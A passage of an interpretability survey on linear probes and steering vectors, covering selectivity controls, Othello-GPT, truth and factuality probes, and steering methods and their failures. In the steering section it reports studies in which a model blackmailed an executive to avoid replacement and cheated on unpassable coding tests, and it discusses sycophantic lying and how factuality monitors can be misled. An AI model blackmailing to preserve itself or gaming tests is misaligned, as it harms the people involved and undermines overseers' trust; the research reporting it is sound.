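The three probes label parts of speech equally well, but the large MLP can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe memorised a good deal too. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and a probe can do well by memorising each word's usual part of speech.

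If so, the score on random labels depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that elicits labels from a model by prompting. The method scored 74.5% on a random-label task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore questions the assumption that random labels isolate what the probe does by itself.

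Newer work designs controls to test for the specific shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, so they detect more than position.

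*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, treats high selectivity as evidence that the activations encode the probed property. Nabi's results suggest that this inference is too strong. A probe trained on random labels scored 49% in that work, so selectivity was about 51 points, yet vocabulary could account for most of the result. Random-label controls can detect memorisation, but not whether the probe relies on a second property that correlates with the intended one. They also don't test whether later layers use the direction.

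### Othello-GPT and the choice of concept

A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, as in the earlier Othello example. In this game, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a network that receives a list of moves and predicts legal next moves. Its training data didn't include the board or the rules. Nonlinear probes could still recover the contents of each square from the network's activations, but linear probes did poorly.

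In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the network and the label "empty" but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "yours". This raised the best accuracy of linear probes from 75% to over 99%.

Reaching 75% accuracy takes little ability to tell the colours apart. A little under half of the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would score about 73%. Choosing the most common state of each square at each move, without using any activations, scores 61.8%.

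A small calculation shows why it matters so much whether discs are labelled black and white or mine and yours. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and t are equal, so black discs have (m, t) = (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white discs have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates them. The value of m alone separates mine from yours perfectly. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply m by t, which would explain why nonlinear probes for colour reached 98.7%.

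Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses these directions. They added the "mine" direction for a square that held an opponent's disc and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the change. But late in the game, the right moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the full board did, so the network probably has another way of finding them besides using the board.

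*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported nearly identical accuracies for the new labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned similar board features.

Being able to relabel concepts makes the linear representation hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can always say that the right labels haven't been found yet. The "mine" and "yours" labels were convincing because using them also led to a correct prediction about the effect of changing the activations.

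### Facts that are common in training data

The finding that linear maps tend to form for facts that are common in the training data comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from a middle-layer activation s for "Miles Davis" to a final activation o that yields "trumpet". Many nonlinear layers lie between the two. A linear relational embedding replaces all of them with a single matrix and offset:

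o ≈ W · s + b

The researchers compute W and b from eight examples, by averaging how the final activation responds to small changes in s. The relation is linear to the extent that the same W and b work for other musicians. In the main test, the researchers edit the activation for Miles Davis in a way that should make the model predict "guitar" instead. They call the share of edits that succeed "causality".

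Merullo and colleagues then counted how often each subject appeared near its object in the training text. For OLMo, a family of models with public training data, that text was about 2 trillion tokens long. Across relations, the correlation between this count and causality was 0.82. Average causality rose above 0.9 once a relation's pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. This held whether the model reached that count early or late in training.

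Results were usually worse for rare relations, even some that the model could answer questions about. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but only 44% of the edits worked. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. The model must have some way of retrieving these facts that a single linear map does not capture, and Merullo and colleagues leave open what it is.

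The link is strong enough that a statistical model could estimate how often a relation's objects appeared in the training data from how linear the relation was. The estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. But the link is only a correlation, measured across a few dozen relations and three language models. Linear maps also form for some relations below the frequency thresholds, and Merullo and colleagues say it is unclear whether common facts are more often represented linearly or whether their linear representations are just easier to find with current methods.

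### Moving a probe to a new domain

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used the same kind of linear map to study hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For example, Osaka is within Japan, which is within Eastern Asia. From each map they derived a vector for every parent category, such as "part of Japan". To read the parent of Osaka, they picked the category whose vector had the largest product with the activation for "Osaka". To test whether the model uses these vectors, they subtracted the vector for the correct parent, added the vector for another, and checked whether the other parent became the more probable continuation.

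In Llama 3.1 8B, the readings were right 52% to 93% of the time, depending on the domain, and the edits succeeded 35% to 67% of the time. In Qwen3 14B, the readings for organisms were right 80% of the time, but only 12% of the edits succeeded. Evidently, vectors can make a hierarchy easy to read from a model's activations yet have little influence on its predictions.

The gap between readings and edits widened when Sakata and colleagues fitted the map on one domain and tested it on another. For many pairs of domains, the readings stayed fairly accurate, but the edits succeeded much less often, and in some cases almost never. The maps worked best when limited to 150 to 250 dimensions, and these dimensions overlapped less between domains than within them. The categories were still arranged similarly in every domain. On a measure of how much two sets of vectors differ in shape, two hierarchies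 typically differed by 0.3 to 2.5, while a hierarchy differed from nouns in ordinary text by about 4.3. The models seem to repeat one pattern in several parts of the vector space, so a vector found in one part may not work in another.

Researchers have run many such tests on truth, partly because a truth direction that worked everywhere could serve as a lie detector. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about cities, and from layer 4 onwards it classified other statements of the same form nearly perfectly. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning that it classified true statements as false and vice versa. A probe would behave this way if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. From the middle layers onwards, probes trained on the plain statements also worked on the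 negated ones.

Probes failed in a different way on harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues used counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations contained the answer, but along a different direction. The five-city statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out an effect of length.

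Even the wording of the prompt changed the truth direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple city statement gave a direction almost at right angles to the one found without the question. The question also helped some probes generalize. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly to city statements without the question, but reached 0.96 with it.

Results are also mixed for probes that predict whether a model's own answers are correct. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that these probes transferred between three sets of factual questions but generally failed on other kinds of task. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

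Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They trained a separate probe in Llama 3.3 70B for each of five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But all five were barely better than chance on sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. Their AUROC there was about 0.55, where chance is 0.5.

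The probes did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies in that setting, because the user expected false ones. A probe for literal truth should score near 0, and a probe for doing what the user expects should score near 1. The probes scored near 0.5, which matches neither prediction.

Yet a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. So two domains can share a truth direction even when probes transfer poorly between them. Suppose the first number in an activation is higher for true statements in every domain, and the second is higher only for true factual statements. A probe trained only on factual statements will tend to use both numbers, and its use of the second will cause errors in other domains. A probe trained on several domains will learn to rely on the first number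 alone.

Ying and colleagues found both general and domain-specific directions. After removing the directions that worked in every domain, they found others that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the rest. The model may not use the general direction even though a probe can read it, since adding it to activations in a smaller Llama model made factual answers slightly worse, while adding most of the specific ones made them slightly better.

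They also found a better way to predict how well a probe works on another probe's data. The ordinary cosine between the two probes explained 56% of the variation, while a cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary a lot explained 98%. This supports Yao and colleagues' point that an angle between directions means little until one chooses a geometry.

Further training can also move directions. Probes transferred between sycophantic lying and the other kinds of truth with an AUROC of 0.74 in the untuned version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a third-party version trained further on school mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The cosine between the reasoning directions before and after this training averaged only 0.45, and it fell to 0.17 at one layer. A direction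 newly fitted after the training still separated the two groups of prompts perfectly.

The low cosine could be a problem for methods such as DiRL, which computes a direction once and keeps it fixed during reinforcement learning. But Nabi tested each direction only on its own version of the model, so the low cosine doesn't show that the old direction would fail on the new version. When two groups are very far apart, many different directions can separate them.

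### Factuality over a conversation

All of these comparisons fit or test a probe on separate sets of prompts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe's readings stay the same within one conversation. Most of its experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

The researchers began with yes/no questions whose answers nobody would dispute, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. A language model wrote the questions, then rewrote each one to have the opposite answer so that a probe couldn't succeed by favouring "yes" or "no". The researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand. These generic questions should have the same answers in any context. For each conversation, they also prepared questions on its topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are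 subjective experiences).

They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and saved the activation at the answer. This gave them activations for both the factual and the non-factual answer to every question, regardless of which one the model would have given. They fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions and tested it on the rest.

To summarise the readings, they used a margin score:

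margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's reading, before conversion to a probability, for an answer to question q, where a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the other answer. Suppose the probe gives the factual answers to two questions readings of 2 and 1.5, and the other answers −1 and −0.5. The margin is 3 + 2 = 5. If the factual answers later get −1 and −0.5 and the other answers get 1 and 0.5, the margin is −2 − 1 = −3, so the probe now ranks the wrong answers higher. Adding the same amount to all four readings would leave the margin unchanged, so a general drift towards "non-factual" cannot make it negative.

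In the first test, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, including a reply that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. Before this exchange, the probe clearly separated factual from non-factual answers to new questions. The announcement reduced the gap between them, and the examples reversed it. The readings of a probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way, as did those of both kinds of probe in Qwen3 14B.

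Lampinen and colleagues thought the probe might have learned to detect the answer the situation called for, which is normally the factual one, so they did not conclude that the model's representation of facts had reversed. They refitted the probe on a training set that included opposite-day versions of the questions, labelled by the facts. A probe that detected only the expected answer would get half of these training examples wrong. They used the refitted probe in the main experiments.

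They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, meaning the probe scored the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. This pattern was consistent across the model's later layers.

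Several variations help to explain the reversal:

- When Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, the result was similar.
- In a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the side the model was playing.
- Science fiction stories that the model supplied at the user's request had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious.
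- After the chakra conversation, an exchange in which the model criticised its own earlier replies moved the margin partly back.
- The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and there was little change in the 4-billion-parameter one.

### Did the representation change, or did the probe never measure factuality?

One interpretation is that the direction does stand for factuality and that the model came to represent different statements as factual. The generic questions support this, because their margin was still positive when the margin for the chakra questions was negative. Only the answers on certain topics had moved along the direction, so its meaning had not reversed in general.

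The other interpretation is that the probe measured something that merely coincides with factuality in ordinary prompts, such as which answer fits the role that the model is playing. The model's own answers point this way. Lampinen and colleagues report how often Gemma answered correctly in each context:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
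|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

After each conversation, the model's answers were wrong on the same topic where the probe's readings reversed, and both the answers and the readings stayed mostly right on general facts. The refitted probe rules out the simplest version of this interpretation, that the direction marks whichever answer the model is about to give. But its training set contained only one kind of reversal, which the prompt announced as a game. The set had no examples of a character who sincerely asserts false things, so the fitting did not favour a direction that would stay fixed in that case.

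A reversal revealed a mistaken label in Othello-GPT, where the same "mine" reading means black on one move and white on the next. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes a similar case in language models. A prompt states that Ruby eats the tuna and Simon eats the guava, then asks what one of them eats. Changing the question from Ruby to Simon shifts the activation in a direction that is nearly the same for other pairs of names, but putting Simon's fact first reverses it. Someone who had tested only one order might have labelled the direction "Simon rather than Ruby", when it distinguishes the person mentioned second from the person mentioned first.

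The label "factual according to the current role" similarly fits more of the results than "factual" does. It predicts the swings in the argument, the small effect of the stories and the stable readings on generic questions, since a character can believe in chakras without holding any particular view about sound in space. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play over changed beliefs as an explanation, but they point out that they studied only a few conversations, that asking a question may itself affect the role, and that they did not find the mechanism.

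The joint training that Ying and colleagues used suggests a way to test the two interpretations. A researcher could train a probe on many role-play conversations, using factually correct labels, and test it on new ones. If the probe worked, the model would still encode the factual answer during role-play, and the earlier probe would have picked the wrong direction. If no such probe worked, the conversation would have changed what a linear probe can read from the activations.

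On either interpretation, someone using the existing probe to monitor the chakra conversation would have mistaken false claims for factual ones. Steering can be just as unreliable. Adding a related direction pushed Gemma towards answering "yes" before any conversation but towards "no" after the chakra conversation, though its effect stayed much the same after the consciousness conversation.

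## Steering: adding a direction and watching behaviour

Unlike a probe, which only reads activations, steering changes an activation and then runs the remaining layers, so it can show whether a direction affects what the model writes.

### How to build a steering vector

The usual method adds the same vector at every token while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the activation away from the concept. Later layers use h′ instead of h.

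Researchers most often find v by taking the difference of means described in the previous section, using texts that show the concept and texts that don't. These texts often come in pairs that share a prompt.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that using the mean difference is optimal in one sense. Let h₊ and h₋ be the activations of a pair with and without the concept. The mean of the differences h₊ − h₋ is the vector v that minimises the average of ‖h₊ − (h₋ + v)‖². This holds for the same reason that the mean of a set of numbers is the value with the smallest average squared distance to them.

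The four statements from the previous section show how steering differs from probing. The false ones had activations (0, 0) and (4, 4), and the true ones (1, 0) and (5, 4). Adding the difference of means, (1, 0), turns each false activation into a true one. Adding the logistic regression direction, (1, −1), instead gives (1, −1) and (5, 3). The probe classifies both as true, but no true statement in the example has either activation, and later layers may respond to them in a way unrelated to truth.

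Im and Li compared the methods on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. On questions about self-awareness, the model gave the target answer 80% of the time when steered with the mean difference and 36% when steered with a classifier's weights. For corrigibility, meaning acceptance of correction by humans, the figures were 90% and 82%. The theorem is about distances between activations, not about behaviour. It guarantees the best result only on average, so the vector can still be wrong for a particular input.

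Steering is a stronger test than probing because the researcher changes the model's activations instead of only reading them. If adding a direction v changes the output, later layers must respond to v in some way.

### Sentiment, personas and emotions

Sentiment was one of the early targets of steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites work from 2023 and 2024 that found directions for it. The results depended on the kind of vector. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes vectors that did well on tasks such as translation but pushed text away from the intended sentiment. Steering can also affect whether a model refuses a request.

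In 2025, Anthropic applied the difference of means to personality traits. The method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). An automated procedure prompts the model to express the trait and to suppress it, and the difference between the two average activations is the persona vector. Researchers can monitor the trait by projecting activations onto this vector. If further training has introduced the trait by accident, they can subtract the vector to suppress it. Researchers later extracted ten such vectors, one for each end of the five standard dimensions of personality, and combined them to control several traits at once.

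In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, then subtracted the average over all emotions to get a vector for each one. These vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

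The researchers first tested the model's preferences by having it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64. They converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities that produced high readings on the "blissful" vector tended to have high scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those with high "hostile" readings tended to have low ones (−0.74). The researchers then steered on the words describing half of the activities, leaving the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, a 212-point gain raises an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77%. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's readings and the model's preferences strongly predicted the effect of steering with that vector (r = 0.85).

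The team also steered an early version of the model in a staged scenario where an AI assistant learns from company emails that a new system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering strength is given as a fraction of an activation's typical length, so a strength of 0.05 means adding a vector 5% as long.

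| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate", 0.05 | 72% |
| Away from "desperate", 0.05 | 0% |
| Towards "calm", 0.05 | 0% |
| Away from "calm", 0.05 | 66% |

On coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of steering along the "desperate" direction increased from −0.1 to 0.1. Steering along the "calm" direction had the opposite effect.

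These are some of the best results for any steering vector. Small changes had large effects, and reversing the vector reversed the effect. Without steering, the "desperate" reading was also higher in versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail, so the steering results seem to reflect something that also happens in ordinary runs.

Some of the results are harder to explain. When steering towards "angry", blackmail was most common at a strength of 0.025 and declined at higher strengths. At 0.1, the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. In the coding tasks, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating without signs of desperation in the text. A narrower label than "desperate", such as "pressure to finish the task by any means", would fit the blackmail and coding results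 about as well. It fits less well with the vector's high activation when a user mentions an eviction notice and asks for no particular task.

### Steering compared with prompting

The experiments on emotions and personas used concepts that seemed likely to matter to a chat model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts from an existing list in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, it used 72 responses that included the concept and 72 ordinary ones. It then tested whether each method could make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

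A language model gave every answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the grades, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any grade makes the score zero, so a vector gets no credit for making the model repeat "bridge" endlessly.

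The researchers also tested how well each method detected the concept in text, measured by AUROC:

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder (directions learned without labels) | 0.695 | 0.165 |
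| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did but steered less than half as well. Detection was easy in this dataset, where a classifier that only counted words, without using activations, scored 0.914.

Asking the model to include the concept worked far better than adding the difference of means, the standard method for finding a direction. But ReFT-r1, which also adds one vector per concept, scored more than twice as high as the difference of means. Better directions therefore existed, so the standard method's weaker result doesn't show that the concepts lack directions.

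The results also depended on the choice of concepts, which came from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder directions. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises these labels as often too fine-grained. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) nearly tripled the autoencoder's score by choosing directions according to their effect on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) relabelled the directions using tags from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites and scored close to LoRA but below prompting.

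Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, examined why prompting does better. They ran the same response through a model with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

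h′ = h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · v

The direction v stays fixed, and a small trained probe with weights w and offset b sets how much of it to add at each token. The best versions compared favourably with prompting on AxBench, so a fixed direction can work much better when the method also learns where to apply it.

Steering loses its advantage over prompting when side effects are taken into account. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on 15 measures such as knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness. No activation steering method made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did without also doing more damage on other measures. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, applied at every layer of the larger Gemma model, raised the concept grade by 1.30 points but worsened the other measures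 by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Side effects generally grew with steering strength.

This damage is a reason to use a prompt instead for practical control. It is also evidence that directions are not specific to single concepts, since adding a vector that represented only its concept should not affect the model's mathematical ability. But some of the damage may occur because adding any large vector can move activations outside the range that later layers normally receive.

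### Why results vary between inputs

The effect of a steering vector can vary widely between inputs, which average scores don't show. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested difference-of-means vectors on two chat models and found that, for many inputs, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. Some behaviours were hard to steer at every layer and strength. Braun explains that part of the variation came from the models' preference for particular answers, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No". Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, which suggests that the difficulty depends more on the behaviour or its dataset than on the model.

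Braun looked for a way to predict whether steering would work, using 36 of these datasets and Llama 2 7B. One dataset tests short-sightedness by offering a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. To build the vector, Braun recorded the activation after each of the two answers and averaged the difference over 250 questions. Braun then measured how much adding the vector raised the score of the short-sighted answer relative to the other on 500 new questions.

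One of the best predictors was how well the individual differences agreed with their average. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Suppose two questions give the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.98 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it. Both pairs give the same steering vector, but it describes neither question in the second pair well. Steering also worked better when the vector separated the two kinds of answer more cleanly.

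Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. But steering might also fail because a dataset mixes several behaviours under one name, each with a good direction of its own. A correlation across datasets cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with or without instructions and worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well, so a successful steering experiment doesn't identify a unique direction for a behaviour. In the earlier example, too, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 7) changed sentiment by the same amount and didn't affect French.

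### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a different explanation for the variation. They still assume that every concept has a fixed direction, but not that the directions of independent concepts are at right angles. In superposition, directions overlap, so steering towards one concept also affects others.

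For an input with activation r, let r′ be the activation for a fluent answer that expresses the target concept. The difference r′ − r is the *central axis* for that input. It is usually a sum of contributions from several concepts, because expressing the target well may also require other changes, such as a more formal tone. Each contribution may have a part perpendicular to the axis, but these parts cancel in the sum.

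A steering vector averaged over many inputs rarely lies exactly along any single input's axis. Its sideways part can point in thousands of directions, so Gao and colleagues summarise them in a two-dimensional *normal plane* at right angles to the axis. The plane's two dimensions are the sideways part of the target concept and the main sideways direction of the remaining concepts. The cylinder is named for this combination of axis and plane. A sideways push helps the target concept appear in some slices of the plane, called *sensitive sectors*, but competing concepts outweigh it in the others.

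The same steering vector can help on one input and fail on another, as a two-number example shows. The first number represents the target concept, the second represents a formal tone, and the steering vector is (3, 2).

- Input A needs a change of (3, 1), made up of (3, 0) from the target and (0, 1) from formality. The steering vector contains the target's contribution once and formality's twice. Formality dominates, so the vector falls outside the sensitive sector.
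- Input B needs (3, −1), so the formality contribution is (0, −1). The same steering vector contains the target's contribution once and formality's −2 times. The target dominates, and the vector falls inside the sensitive sector.

With only two numbers, the "plane" shrinks to a line and each sector to one side of it.

According to the theory, we can predict the size of the sideways push from the axis, but not its effect. When there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis, and the sensitive sector depends on the mixture. So someone who knows both the axis and the steering vector still cannot reliably tell whether the vector will work on a given input.

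The researchers tested the theory on 100 AxBench concepts, mainly in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. When they shrank the sideways part of a steering vector, it took stronger steering to make the concept appear, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. They also checked whether inputs with similar axes responded to steering at similar strengths. The correlation was −0.034, effectively zero, as the theory predicts.

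The evidence for sectors is less direct. Noisy measurements would also produce a correlation near zero. To map the cylinder for one input, the team trained vectors of 20 different lengths to produce a target answer, then took the three main directions in which those vectors varied. These directions accounted for 95% of the variation, but any set of vectors has three main directions, so finding them does not show that a cylinder exists. The team then added vectors at different positions around each cylinder and measured the loss, which is low when the target answer is likely and the original answer is unlikely.

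If the theory is right, steering can be unreliable even when concepts are perfectly linear. Braun draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar failures. On both accounts, one vector cannot work equally well for every input.

### Random-direction controls

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change what a model writes. A control experiment therefore adds a random vector of the same length as the steering vector v, at the same layer and tokens. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64, so a random vector of length 5 moves the activation only about 0.08 along v. If the random vector has the same effect as v, then v's direction doesn't explain the result.

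Gao and colleagues ran a control of this kind on their cylinders in Gemma 2B, replacing the axis and plane with random directions:

| Loss | Trained directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38.72 | 39.80 |
| Range along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
| Range around the plane | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The trained directions clearly have more structure, partly because the training chose vectors that affect this loss. The range around the plane, where the sectors should appear, is also small, at about a twelfth of the range along the axis. The control rules out an effect that any direction would produce, but it does not show that sectors explain most steering failures.

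As a different control, Yang and colleagues shuffle the training examples between the "concept" and "no concept" groups and then compute the difference of means as usual. The resulting vector reflects how activations vary in real text but has no systematic connection to the concept. This is probably a stricter control than a purely random direction, because activations may hardly vary along a random direction and later layers may hardly respond to it.

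AxBench's main score tables have no random vector, so it is hard to say whether the linear probe's 0.098 reflects weak steering or none.

In the emotion experiments, the other emotions serve as a kind of control. The "desperate" and "calm" vectors came from the same procedure and had opposite effects at the same strength, so the size of the added vector cannot explain the difference. This comparison is more demanding than one with a random vector because it tests whether the particular emotion matters. It works less well for "happy" and "sad", which both reduced blackmail. Random vectors of the same length would help show whether these two emotions share this effect or whether adding most vectors of that length makes blackmail less likely.

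## Constructed counterexamples: directions that steer without a fixed meaning

A random-direction control can show that a steering vector's effect depends on its direction. It doesn't show whether the direction has the same effect at other strengths, or whether the model uses it when processing ordinary text. Researchers have constructed vectors that steer successfully but lack one or both of these properties.

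### One vector for four tasks

A single vector can steer a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how much of it one adds. In experiments on common language models, Hewitt (2026), *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found such a vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steers for the first task alone, adding α₂v steers for the second alone, and so on. One task is to respond to prompts such as "Write a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop" with text that another language model classifies as negative.

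Hewitt used gradient descent, rather than averages, to find the v that maximises a "KL-regularized likelihood". In an objective of this kind, the likelihood term favours vectors that make example responses for the task more probable. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, discourages vectors that change the model's predictions more than the task requires.

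The second experiment produced two vectors that each steer for a different task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task.

Each result violates one of Olah's two conditions for linearity. In the first experiment, a longer v gives a different property instead of more of the same one, so the feature's intensity doesn't determine the length of its vector. In the second, the sum of two vectors gives text with neither property, so the features don't combine by addition.

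Nothing in the design of a transformer rules this out. An earlier note by Hewitt, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, points out that a vector added at one layer changes the input to every later layer, and that those layers are not linear. A few invented neurons show how strength alone can select a behaviour. Let s be the amount of v in an activation, and suppose a later layer computes

ReLU(s − 1) − 2 × ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

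This equals 1 when s is 2, and 0 when s is at most 1 or at least 3. Three more neurons with thresholds of 3, 4 and 5 give a second output that equals 1 when s is 4 and 0 when s is 2. The same direction then triggers one behaviour at strength 2 and another at strength 4.

Sums can work in a similar way. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two vectors, each either 0 or 1. Then ReLU(s₁ − s₂) equals 1 only when the first vector is present without the second, ReLU(s₂ − s₁) equals 1 only when the second is present without the first, and ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 1) equals 1 only when both are present.

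In this example the activation is still a sum of vectors, and only the later layers' response to it is nonlinear. Hewitt's experiments likewise test how a model responds to an added vector, not how it turns text into activations. Superposition itself depends on nonlinear responses, since in the pentagon example a ReLU had to remove false readings. A defender of the hypothesis could therefore accept both results and still maintain that the model stores its own features as directions, but would have to give up the claim that every direction that steers is one of those features.

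Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but objects to researchers basing their intuitions on linearity when the evidence supports only "an interesting, surprising amount" of it. Hewitt recommends judging methods for controlling and monitoring models by how well they perform in demanding evaluations.

### Are optimised vectors natural?

The main objection is that the vectors are artificial. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of numbers at once, so it may find combinations that ordinary text never produces. A vector found this way would be evidence about how the model handles strange inputs, but little evidence about the directions it normally uses.

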